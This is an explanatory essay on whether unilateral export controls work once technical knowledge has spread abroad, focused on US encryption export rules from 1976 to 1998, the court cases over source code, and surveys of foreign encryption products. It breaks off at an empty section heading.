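# Whether unilateral export restrictions work once the knowledge behind a technology has spread

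## What export controls are and why spread knowledge is said to defeat them

An export control is a rule that requires government permission to transfer goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. Governments use these controls mainly to keep weapons, and goods that help make them, away from rivals. A control is unilateral when one country applies it but other countries able to supply the same thing do not, and multilateral when the main supplier countries agree to apply it together.

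Critics of unilateral controls argue that they stop working once the knowledge behind a technology has spread. Foreigners who understand the technology will make and sell it, so the target still gets the technology and the country that imposed the control only loses sales. The modern form of this argument comes from the dispute over American encryption exports in the 1990s.

### Licences and the two lists

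Most American exports need no permission, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Classification*. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs the main licensing system, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). To find out whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter works through the questions in the Bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

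The Commerce Control List gives each listed item a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then finds the destination on a country chart. An X where the country's row meets the column for that reason means the sale needs a licence, unless a standing exception in the regulations covers it. Sales to some buyers or for some uses need a licence whatever the chart shows.

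The Commerce list covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Weapons and other military goods are on a separate list, the US Munitions List, which the State Department runs under a different statute, the Arms Export Control Act. Exporters would much rather have their goods on the Commerce list. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) compared the licensing rules at the time. The State Department could refuse a licence simply because the export was against the national interest, had no deadline, and was not subject to court review. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for refusal, and could be challenged in court.

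Items can move from one list to the other. In a Federal Register rule (2025), the State Department removed certain anti-jam antennas for satellite navigation from the Munitions List. GPS World reported that it did so because the antennas no longer gave a critical military advantage and civilian use was growing.

### When knowledge counts as an export

Sharing knowledge can count as an export even if nothing is shipped abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Technology can be released through conversation or by letting someone inspect a machine closely enough to learn how it works. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled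 process to a visiting foreign colleague.

The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* tells researchers that the deemed export rules exist because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. US citizens, green card holders and people with protected status are exempt. For everyone else, the Commerce rules count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the munitions rules, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, count every citizenship the person has ever held.

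The Commerce rules generally do not cover published information. Technology or software is "published" once the public can get it with no restriction on passing it on, for instance from a library, an open conference or a website. The rules also generally exclude patents, the content of ordinary university courses, and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. But they still cover published files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun, and published encryption software unless it meets further conditions.

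The practical case for the exemption is that requiring a licence cannot make public information secret again. Another argument is that secrecy harms research: a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review, cited by the National Research Council, concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would chill scientific work and eventually weaken American technology and, with it, American security.

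The exemption covers only the knowledge. A machine built entirely from published papers still needs an export licence if it is on the list. American law can therefore restrict a product while leaving the knowledge behind it open to the world, and critics expect controls to fail in this situation.

### Foreign availability in law

Congress took up the objection well before the encryption dispute. In the Export Administration Act of 1969, it recommended for the first time that licensing officials consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get a comparable item, in sufficient quantity and quality, from sources outside the controlling country. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment barred unilateral national security controls on items with foreign availability.

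The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* turns the idea into a test with four criteria:

- The item is available in fact to the country in question, which either makes it or can obtain it from a third country.
- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- The quality is comparable, judged by function, technological approach, performance, service life and similar characteristics.
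- The quantity is sufficient to make the American control ineffective.

For a list of mostly communist and formerly communist states, a "sufficient" quantity is one that meets the country's military needs, even if its civilian industry goes short. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that an item passes the test, the national security control is lifted unless the President overrides the finding. A President who does so must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to close off the foreign source.

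The procedure was tested in practice on chip-making equipment. In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for the semiconductor industry, told the Bureau that China was producing plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into chips, comparable to the ones American firms needed a licence to sell there. Bureau staff visited a manufacturer in China and a chip plant there that was using a Chinese machine. In February, the government published a notice in the Federal Register (2015) accepting the claim on every criterion.

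The United States applied this control as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier countries that keep a common list of sensitive goods, so the control was not even unilateral. Agreement among the members did not help, because the new supplier was in the target country. That May, the rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) opened a licence exception for the machines. By then the Bureau had proposed that the whole group drop them from the list.

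SEMI would have had no such procedure to use for a munition. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress last updated in 2001, notes that the Arms Export Control Act allows the State Department to consider foreign availability but does not require it to. The President moved encryption items from the Munitions List to the Commerce list in 1996, but the Bureau's procedure expressly excludes those items.

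The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed the 1979 statute behind the procedure and put a statement of policy in its place. In that statement, Congress said that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources "generally are less effective" in keeping those items from end users, and that the government should use such controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. Congress called multilateral controls the most effective kind.

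This is much softer than the 1988 language because Congress replaced a prohibition with a general observation and a caution, which an administration can satisfy by naming a specific security interest. The Act also requires the executive branch, in a separate section of the U.S. Code, to establish a process for assessing comparable quality and sufficient quantity. As of June 2026, the Bureau's written procedure was still based on the repealed 1979 Act. Its list of "controlled countries" still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been NATO allies since 2004, and this suggests that the procedure is not in regular use.

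### The argument in four conditions

Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, give the critics' case in its short form: controls may be ineffective where the technology is available from foreign sources, and they may also put American firms at a disadvantage. The step from "foreigners know how to make it" to that conclusion is longer than it looks. What the critics predict is a supply shift, meaning that suppliers elsewhere, including new ones in the target country, replace the restricted exports. A supply shift has four conditions:

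1. The knowledge is abroad.
2. Someone there can produce at scale.
3. That producer is free and willing to sell to the target.
4. Buyers switch to the new product.

If all of them hold, the target gets the capability anyway, and the controlling country loses sales and influence. The National Research Council observed that licensing let the US government learn in detail what American encryption products could do, and that its decisions had shaped what was sold internationally. If a foreign maker doesn't need an American licence, the government can't use licensing to learn about its products or influence what it sells.

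Smuggling restricted goods to a forbidden user through intermediaries is known as diversion. In these cases, the goods still come from the original maker. Better enforcement can reduce diversion, but it cannot stop a rival from making the goods in its own factory.

Each condition can fail. The knowledge condition, for example, can fail because a published paper rarely contains everything needed to make a technology work. The deemed export rule rests on the view that people learn things in a laboratory that they could not learn from the literature. A country may have every relevant publication and still lack engineers who have done the job before.

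Production at scale is a separate problem, and its difficulty depends heavily on the technology. Copying software costs almost nothing, so one competent foreign programmer may be enough. Hardware needs factories, which need equipment that the controlling country may also restrict. A foreign producer could therefore have a working prototype of comparable quality while being far from able to make a sufficient quantity.

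A capable producer may also be unable or unwilling to sell. Its own government can forbid the sale, which is why the United States and its allies began to coordinate their controls on the Soviet bloc in 1949. American law can also apply directly to the foreign producer. In general, a foreign-made product falls under US rules when controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% for a few embargoed destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's foreign direct product rules also cover certain goods that contain no American parts but were made with American technology or in a plant built with it. A control adopted by only one government may therefore bind firms in many countries, if those firms fear the penalties or value their access to American suppliers.

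Customers can avoid a foreign product that matches the American one on paper because it is more expensive or does not work with what they already own. None of the Bureau's four criteria concerns whether buyers actually switch. A catalogue showing that foreign products exist gives little evidence of how many people rely on them.

Critics reasonably reply that a condition that isn't met today may be met in five years, and that the control may hasten this by giving a buyer cut off from American goods a strong reason to pay for a local industry. Defenders answer that a determined rival would have paid for one anyway. Much of the disagreement over particular cases is about what would have happened without the control, which is hard to settle because nobody can observe it. The legal test does not help, because it concerns what is available now.

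### Denial, delay and an invented example

A control can aim to keep a capability from the target altogether (denial) or to make it arrive later and at higher cost (delay). One willing supplier with enough capacity defeats denial, but it defeats delay only if it arrives quickly. The National Research Council found that the encryption controls were meant to delay both the spread of strong encryption and its use. It also found that senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to listen in would shrink in the long run, so they already believed that the target would eventually get the technology.

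But almost any control delays something, so anyone who defends a control by pointing to delay should estimate how long the delay lasted and explain what benefit it brought.

In an invented example, a country makes 60% of the world's supply of some machine, and rivals make the rest. The target needs 100 machines a year and has been buying 60 from the country and 40 from its rivals. The country then stops selling to the target, while the rivals keep supplying their 40. At the end of each year, the rivals raise their annual deliveries until the gap closes. In one case they add 6 machines each time, a tenth of the lost supply, and in the other they add up to 30, half of it.

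| Time since the ban | Annual shortfall if rivals replace a tenth each year | Annual shortfall if rivals replace half each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 54 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| 3 years | 42 of 100 | 0 |
| 5 years | 30 of 100 | 0 |

Over the first five years, the seller forgoes 300 sales in both cases. The target goes without 240 machines in the slow case, more than two and a half times the 90 it goes without in the fast one. If the ban then ends, rivals hold half of the seller's former business in the slow case and all of it in the fast case.

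The effect of a shortfall depends on what the machines are for. Suppose the target's armed forces need 20 a year and get them first. The 40 machines from the rivals cover that from the first day, so the ban has no military effect, even though civilian industry has too few machines for ten years in the slow case. If the target instead wants to run a project that needs 90 machines a year, it has to wait nine years in the slow case and two in the fast one.

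The rivals might not need to build any more machines. If the target is a small part of the world market and the machines are interchangeable, they can send it 60 that they would have sold elsewhere, and the customers they drop can buy from the country that imposed the ban. The gap then closes as fast as buyers and sellers can rearrange their contracts, and the controlling country loses hardly any sales overall. Knowledge is equally widespread in every version of the example, so the results differ because of how fast rivals can produce, whom they will supply and how readily their machines replace the missing ones.

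## Encryption: the export rules and how the knowledge got out, 1976 to 1998

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer, the key is a string of bits, and the scrambling method is called the algorithm. Until the 1970s, the US government kept the best algorithms secret, and governments bought most of the encryption equipment that companies made. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, dominated the field.

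It lost that position within a few years. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed an algorithm, based on work at IBM, for protecting unclassified government data, and recommended it to businesses too. The algorithm became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA had recommended changes to the design, and because the key shrank from 128 bits to 56, some people suspected sabotage. The National Research Council agreed that the shorter key made DES considerably weaker, but some of the agency's other changes seem to have strengthened it against an attack that few outsiders knew about then. Businesses adopted DES anyway, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

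The other advance came from universities. With DES, sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can communicate, which is awkward for people who have never met. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a linked private key, which is needed to read it. A year later three mathematicians at MIT built a working system, RSA, from the idea (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015).

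The NSA tried to gain some control over this research. One of its employees, acting unofficially, warned an engineering society that a conference talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk. The agency also put a secrecy order on a patent application from University of Wisconsin professor George Davida, but the order did not last. In 1980 the agency offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it check every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that the National Science Foundation would keep funding this research too.

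*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) says the government wanted the kind of power over cryptography research that it claimed over nuclear weapons research, where information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers could voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing. These reviews began in 1980, and by 1996 the NSA had asked for only a few changes.

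### Why the government turned to products

According to Diffie and Landau, officials soon saw that they could control what people used, even if they could not control what people published. Diffie was hardly neutral, since he had co-invented public-key cryptography and testified to Congress against the government's plans, but this explanation fits the law of the time. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, and nobody made a serious effort to get Congress to change that. Exports, however, already needed a licence. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, by the export lawyers Altman and McGlone, described export control as the NSA's only effective way to limit the encryption in use overseas.

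A control on products can have an effect even when everyone can read the papers, because most people encrypt only if the software they already use does it for them. It can also affect people in the country that imposes it. Diffie and Landau point out that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and that selling two versions of a product was expensive. If a company sold a stronger version at home, foreign customers could also see that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everybody.

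The National Research Council found that the controls had two official purposes, to delay the spread of encryption and to give the government a view into what companies were developing. Delay was valuable because of how interception works. Equipment that scans large volumes of traffic must decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau explain that if few people encrypt, encryption itself marks a message as interesting. If many people do, even weakly, the interceptor's disks fill up with messages that may be worthless. The NSA could therefore gain from slowing general use even if its most important targets already had excellent encryption. The council noted that major powers generally did, because they developed their own.

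### Forty bits

The State Department treated encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence. The department relied almost entirely on the NSA in deciding what to license. Approval could take weeks or months, and the exporter had to name the final customer, which a company selling through resellers often could not do.

The government loosened the rules in steps. From 1983 one licence could cover many customers. By 1990 the Commerce Department had taken over regulation of products that only checked a user's identity or showed whether someone had altered the data. Products made specifically for banking could use encryption of any strength, and American-owned companies abroad could usually get a licence to use stronger products internally.

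In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on a quick way to move ordinary commercial software to the Commerce Department's list. The program had to use RC2 or RC4, two algorithms owned by RSA Data Security, with a key of no more than 40 bits, and had to prevent users from changing the algorithm or lengthening the key. The maker also had to encrypt test data from the State Department and send back the correct result. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The rules made no exception for software that foreigners could already get elsewhere.

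Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, and at that rate trying every 40-bit key would take 15 days. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so the same search would take 65,536 (2^16) times as long.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second |
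| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | about 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years |

An attacker finds the right key, on average, after trying half of them. The search can also be split among machines, so a thousand such machines could try every 56-bit key in less than three years. The table also assumes that the attacker has no shortcut. In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found one in the browser Netscape Navigator, which chose its keys so predictably that a single workstation could find them within hours.

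The first widely reported search of this kind came in the summer of 1995. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt a recorded order to Netscape's online shop, which was encrypted with a 40-bit key. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, and found the key in eight days after trying a little more than half of the possibilities. Another group had found it about two hours earlier.

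The student was Andrew Twyman of MIT, who did the same job in under eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. The manufacturer's press release, *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days* (Golombek, 1996), put the cost at $584 per message. That is roughly eight days' share of the purchase price if the computer runs continuously for three years, so it leaves out electricity and staff. The press release was also an advertisement for the computer. Still, even several times that amount would be little to pay for a valuable trade secret.

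A year later, Goldberg (1997) announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had broken a 40-bit challenge from RSA Data Security in just under three and a half hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that 56-bit DES was vulnerable too. It had used specialised chips to build a machine, for less than $250,000, that could find a DES key in less than three days, compared with the 2,750 years in the table.

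These results embarrassed companies that had to sell 40-bit products abroad. The government wanted exported encryption to be weak, so the results do not show that the control was failing at its purpose. But every break gave foreign customers another reason to look for something stronger.

### Longer keys in return for access

The government's other idea was to allow strong encryption as long as it could get the keys. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with a secret 80-bit algorithm from the NSA. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and both would have to release their halves before the police could listen in. Kehl and colleagues report that two of the 320 public comments were favourable.

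The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but it had few buyers. A few months after its adoption, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access.

The same bargain then moved into the export rules. In 1995 the administration proposed easier exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved third party held a spare key. By 1996 it was calling this arrangement "key recovery", and it made a broader offer. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* gives the terms of the rule that the Commerce Department issued on 30 December 1996:

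- Products with key recovery could have keys of any length.
- Products without it could have 56-bit keys, after a one-time review, if the company developed a key recovery system within two years.
- Licences for those 56-bit products ran for six months at a time, and the government would not renew them if the company fell behind.

The same rule carried out the transfer of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In his memorandum on the move, Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the economic importance of the market. But exporters gained less than they might have expected, because the licensing staff also moved to Commerce and the Justice Department got a vote.

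Exporters did not gain the right to argue that comparable products already existed abroad. The executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) declared that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. It added that the facts about foreign products could not be debated in public or in court without exposing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign products but did not have to, and critics could hardly test the Secretary's judgment because the evidence was secret.

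Some companies built key recovery products, and some customers wanted them, because a business that loses a key loses its data. But companies objected to the government's role, since they doubted that anyone would buy encryption if the US government could obtain the key. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition against mandatory key recovery and controls on strong encryption. Soon afterwards the Commerce Secretary, William Daley, said that the policy was right but its implementation had failed.

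In September 1998 the administration dropped the condition for 56-bit products. After a one-time review, companies could sell them to any country except seven that the government accused of supporting terrorism. Products of any strength could go to 46 countries if a third party could supply the key or the unscrambled text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier, and the industry complained that the new limit was already out of date. The administration kept the general limits on key length until January 2000.

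### Books, disks and the courts

While the government negotiated over key lengths, programmers were testing whether it could control code at all. Customs officers can inspect hardware, but a disk holding an encryption program looks like any other disk. The National Research Council described algorithms as "pure knowledge" that can cross a border in someone's head. Three Americans challenged the export controls in court, and all three cases concerned source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A computer must translate it into object code before running it.

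In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code for several encryption algorithms. The department told him the book did not need one of its licences. When he then asked about a disk containing the same code, the department told him the disk was a munition.

Karn sued, and lost in March 1996. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing what the executive puts on the Munitions List, so he dismissed the claim that the department had abused its discretion by treating the disk differently. He also rejected Karn's constitutional claims. On free speech, he found that the government was regulating the disk without regard to the ideas on it, which is easier to justify than censoring a particular message. After the transfer to the Commerce Department,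 an appeals court sent the case back to the lower court.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-size output that nobody can reverse. He thought the distinction was absurd, and to prove it he wrote Snuffle, a program of under four printed pages that turns a hash function into an encryption system. According to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), the State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, his paper about it and a set of instructions in plain English. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

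The district judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. In December she found that the State Department's licensing was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking (Patel 1996, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*). In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the new Commerce rules, which treated encryption software more harshly than other software. She forbade the government to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but suspended the order during the appeal.

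An appeals panel upheld her ruling by two to one in May 1999. Writing for the majority, Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. She objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that there was no time limit on a decision once it reached the President, and that applicants could not go to court. The ruling did not establish a right to export an ordinary commercial program, because she gave no opinion on object code, the form in which companies normally sell software.

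The appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew that opinion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel ruled that he no longer had standing to sue.

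In the third case, Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the Commerce rules as they applied to encryption software. Judge Gwin rejected his free speech claim on 2 July 1998 and said he disagreed with Patel, as Karn's lawyers at Venable (1998) reported in their own case. In 2000 an appeals court reversed his ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back without deciding whether the rules, which had changed by then, were lawful. None of the three cases settled whether the government may require a licence before someone publishes encryption code.

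### PGP and the legal ways out

The distinction between books and disks mattered most for Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released this email encryption program in 1991. It combined published techniques and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies spread over the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation.

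Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the book's publication. Diffie and Landau suggest that the book helps explain why the case against Zimmermann ended, but that is a guess. The Commerce Department continued to exempt printed code in the 1996 rules but reserved the right to restrict pages that are easy to scan.

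American companies had other lawful ways around the rules. They could sell a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which would add encryption and resell the program, or they could work with an independent company abroad that relied on public knowledge. RSA Data Security, whose algorithms were part of the 1992 agreement, announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. The National Research Council thought this software might protect data better than anything American companies could export under the easy rules.

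By 1998 an American company had used a book to get its encryption software sold abroad. Network Associates had bought Zimmermann's company but could not export its version of PGP, because the program had a 128-bit key and no key recovery. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had built its own version from a book by Zimmermann. The Congressional Research Service reports that Network Associates considered this legal because anyone could export the book and Network Associates had given the Swiss company no technical help. A Dutch firm sold the Swiss version under the PGP name.

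Opponents of the controls presented the Swiss project as proof that the government could not stop strong encryption from spreading. It was good evidence that competent programmers abroad could rebuild an American product from printed pages. But an older version of PGP was already on the internet. The project added a version that foreign businesses could buy from a supplier.

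## Encryption: did foreign suppliers fill the gap?

The Swiss version of PGP was only one foreign product. To find out whether foreign firms in general were replacing what American companies could not sell, critics of the controls counted foreign encryption products, while the government asked its embassies how American companies were doing in each market. They reached different conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

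### Counting the products

In May 1993, the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, commissioned the best-known count of encryption products from Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a computer security company. The researchers collected names from trade magazines, industry surveys and requests on the internet, then asked the makers for product literature and telephoned them when details were unclear. That October, TIS's president, Walker (1993), told a House subcommittee that they had found 264 foreign products from 21 countries. Of these, 123 used DES, whose 56-bit key was too long for ordinary American exports.

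A government official had already objected that the existence of foreign products proved little without measuring their effect on the market. Walker replied that, for other goods, the Commerce Department considered only whether foreign products existed. This fairly described the foreign availability test, which did not apply to encryption, but it did not answer the objection.

The survey continued until December 1997, when it listed 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the survey and raised the foreign total to 805 products from 35 countries. The researchers found the 149 additional products in only three weeks. They posted appeals on mailing lists and looked through buyers' guides, but found most of the products with web search engines.

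They were not neutral. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP. Nobody seems to have shown that they invented or double-counted products, though. The more serious problems concern what the totals mean.

At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used an algorithm stronger than DES, such as Triple DES or the Swiss algorithm IDEA. Many of the others used 56-bit DES, which American companies could by then sell to most of the world. A large part of the list therefore offered foreign buyers nothing stronger than they could get from an American supplier.

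The growth in the totals is also hard to interpret. The 1993 survey left out voice and fax encryption, which the later database covered. Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a company that made five. Some of the growth certainly came from new products, including a group from Mitsubishi Electric in Japan, but nobody can say how much of the rest came from more thorough searching.

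When the National Research Council examined the survey, TIS had brochures for all of the 800-plus American and foreign products then on its list, but physical copies of fewer than 10%. Some of the listed products may therefore not have been available to buy.

Walker described test purchases in which TIS ordered programs from Israeli, British, Danish, German and Russian makers, and all of them arrived within days. But the orders came from the United States, so although they showed that foreign firms would sell to a friendly country, they did not show what would happen if a government that the NSA was watching placed the order.

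### What the government found

The Commerce Department and the NSA completed their own study in July 1995 and released it in January 1996 with much of the text blacked out. The NSA also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to keep the controls. The executive summary, which Banisar (1996) circulated for a privacy group in *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability*, made a distinction missing from the product counts.

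American companies supplied about 75% of the general-purpose software products, such as word processors and databases, on foreign markets, including all of those with built-in encryption. Foreign competition in encryption came from separate security programs, where British, German and Israeli firms were strong. Even there, local firms often won customers in their own country partly because they could work closely with them, an advantage that did not depend on American export controls.

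Commerce staff asked embassies in 31 countries about demand and the American share of the market. Sources in 14 countries thought the controls were limiting the American share, while sources in seven saw little or no effect. In most countries, American sales were keeping pace with demand. The exceptions were Switzerland, Denmark and the United Kingdom, where sources reported a falling American share and blamed the controls.

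This evidence was also weak. The embassies' sources had few import statistics, and encryption made up only 1–3% of the software market. The department also sent a questionnaire to 206 software companies and other interested parties, and 36 makers of encryption software completed it. Only one could give specific examples of a foreign competitor winning a sale because the US government had refused a licence. In the Senate testimony *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, the Commerce official Reinsch (1996) called the response disappointing and concluded that many companies could not or would not quantify their losses.

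The controls could have done serious harm even though few licences were refused, because companies that never applied couldn't be refused. Only seven of the companies that answered used the State Department's licensing system. Larger companies built a weak version that they knew would qualify for export. Many small security firms sold only at home, although they told the department that foreigners were keen to buy.

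The finding on general-purpose software matters most for whether foreign suppliers had filled the gap, because few people go out of their way to use a separate encryption program. The National Research Council added that corporate customers were unlikely to rely on a program from the internet with no reputable company behind it. It concluded that foreign suppliers had "yet to fill the void" left by American products. In terms of the four conditions, the knowledge had spread abroad and foreign firms could make encryption products, but most were not making products that many buyers would switch to.

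### Were the foreign products any good?

For its part of the study, the NSA obtained 28 foreign programs from 22 makers and had its codebreakers examine them. The published version omits the results, although its press release said that some programs were less secure than advertised. The Commerce Department later claimed that American encryption was superior overall. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe (1998) objected that outsiders could hardly rebut this claim when the analysis was secret. Wolfe taught computer security in New Zealand and was writing for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argued that anyone who knew the mathematics could become a good cryptographer, and cited IDEA as a foreign algorithm that experts rated very highly.

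However, a good algorithm doesn't guarantee a secure product. The National Research Council read the manuals of some of the foreign products on the TIS list and found that several handled keys badly. One British program made its DES keys from a password that could be a single character long. The recommended minimum was six characters, but the program accepted only letters and digits and ignored capitals, which leaves about 2.2 billion possible six-character passwords. Trying them all at 830,000 a second, the speed of the MIT student's search, would take about 44 minutes.

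A Danish product limited the DES key to eight typed characters. A user who chose only lower-case letters would have about 209 billion possible keys, less than a fifth as many as the 40-bit American products that foreign customers were complaining about. An Israeli product let the user set the minimum key length to zero and had a "super-password" supplied by the maker.

The council thought proper testing would have found more flaws, since companies do not publicize their mistakes. But it had no reason to believe that American security programs were better on average. It cited a reviewer with no training in cryptography who tried eight popular American programs with encryption features. Using common programming tools, he got into the protected files of four of them in less than two hours.

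Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, with good and bad ones on both sides. They based this on products the survey team had bought or downloaded over the years, but published no test results. Their conclusion is close to the council's and compatible with the NSA's finding that some foreign products fell short.

Foreign encryption products varied in quality, so what a buyer got depended partly on how well it could judge them. A foreign intelligence service with competent cryptographers could pick one of the good products. An ordinary company usually had to rely on the seller's claims, and the Commerce and NSA study found that customers sometimes chose foreign products that only seemed stronger than American ones. In those cases the American company lost the sale, although the NSA may still have been able to read the messages. Poor foreign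 products may therefore have limited the damage to intelligence, but they did much less to protect American exporters.

### Brokat and other firms that gained

The best-documented foreign winner was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994 to write software for banks. European banks wanted to offer services over the internet, but their customers used export versions of Netscape and Microsoft browsers, which had only 40-bit encryption. Brokat's program ran on the bank's server. When a customer connected, the server sent the browser a small program that set up a link with 128-bit encryption.

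*U.S. Restrictions on Exports Aid German Software Maker*, a New York Times report (Andrews, 1997), described Brokat, a German company that could barely hire fast enough. Its staff had grown from 30 to 110 in a year, and its customers included more than 30 large banks and financial institutions. One was Deutsche Bank's online subsidiary, which had about 110,000 internet customers. Netscape and Microsoft had to work with Brokat to sell internet software to Germany's biggest banks. A Netscape executive complained that he could sell a good product to Citibank but not to Deutsche Bank.

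In September 1998 a committee that advised the Commerce Secretary on encryption exports put Brokat's share of the European internet banking market at 50%. Brokat had 250 employees by then, including 20 at an American branch. According to the committee's findings, which Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, encryption brought in 10% or less of Brokat's revenue. The company used encryption to win a bank as a customer and then sold it a much larger system. American companies could therefore lose far more than the encryption sales.

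All four conditions held in this market, and the shift took about four years. But Brokat did not replace the American browsers, which its customers kept using. American companies also lost business because of the control in a market where the government had relatively little reason to want weak encryption. Officials made an exception for banking products because they wanted the financial system to be secure, but it did not help a company selling a general-purpose browser.

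An American bank could import Brokat's German software freely, but it still needed permission under the export rules to send the small encryption program to customers abroad. The Commerce Department gave American banks that permission in 1997 (Steptoe, *BROKAT Announces U.S. Government Approval*, 1997).

Other foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. Hoffman and colleagues collected examples, almost all from company websites:

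- Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised that there were no "political" restrictions on the length of its keys.
- JCP, in Britain, called exported American encryption tools "crippled".
- Utimaco, in Germany, guaranteed that no national rule required it to deposit customers' keys, an obvious reference to the American government's plans for key recovery.

Some governments made similar arguments. In January 1999 an Indian defence research agency warned that exported American products were too weak to rely on. The official body that received the warning said it might require Indian financial institutions to buy Indian security software. The committee advising the Commerce Secretary reported that foreign customers often heard from their own governments and local sellers that all American products had a back door. It added that some countries would never trust foreign security products and used the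 argument because it was convenient.

The advertisements show that sellers expected the American rules to put buyers off, but not how many buyers changed their minds. The sales figures of successful foreign firms are not much better as evidence, since firms such as Check Point and Data Fellows clearly succeeded for reasons besides being foreign. Check Point, an Israeli company that led the firewall market, took in almost $44 million in the first quarter of 1999, 37% more than a year earlier, but 45% of its revenue came from the United States, where American competitors could sell encryption of any strength. Data Fellows, a Finnish company that boasted of its freedom from the American rules, said that its sales had doubled every year since 1988, but it also sold antivirus software.

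### Moving the work abroad

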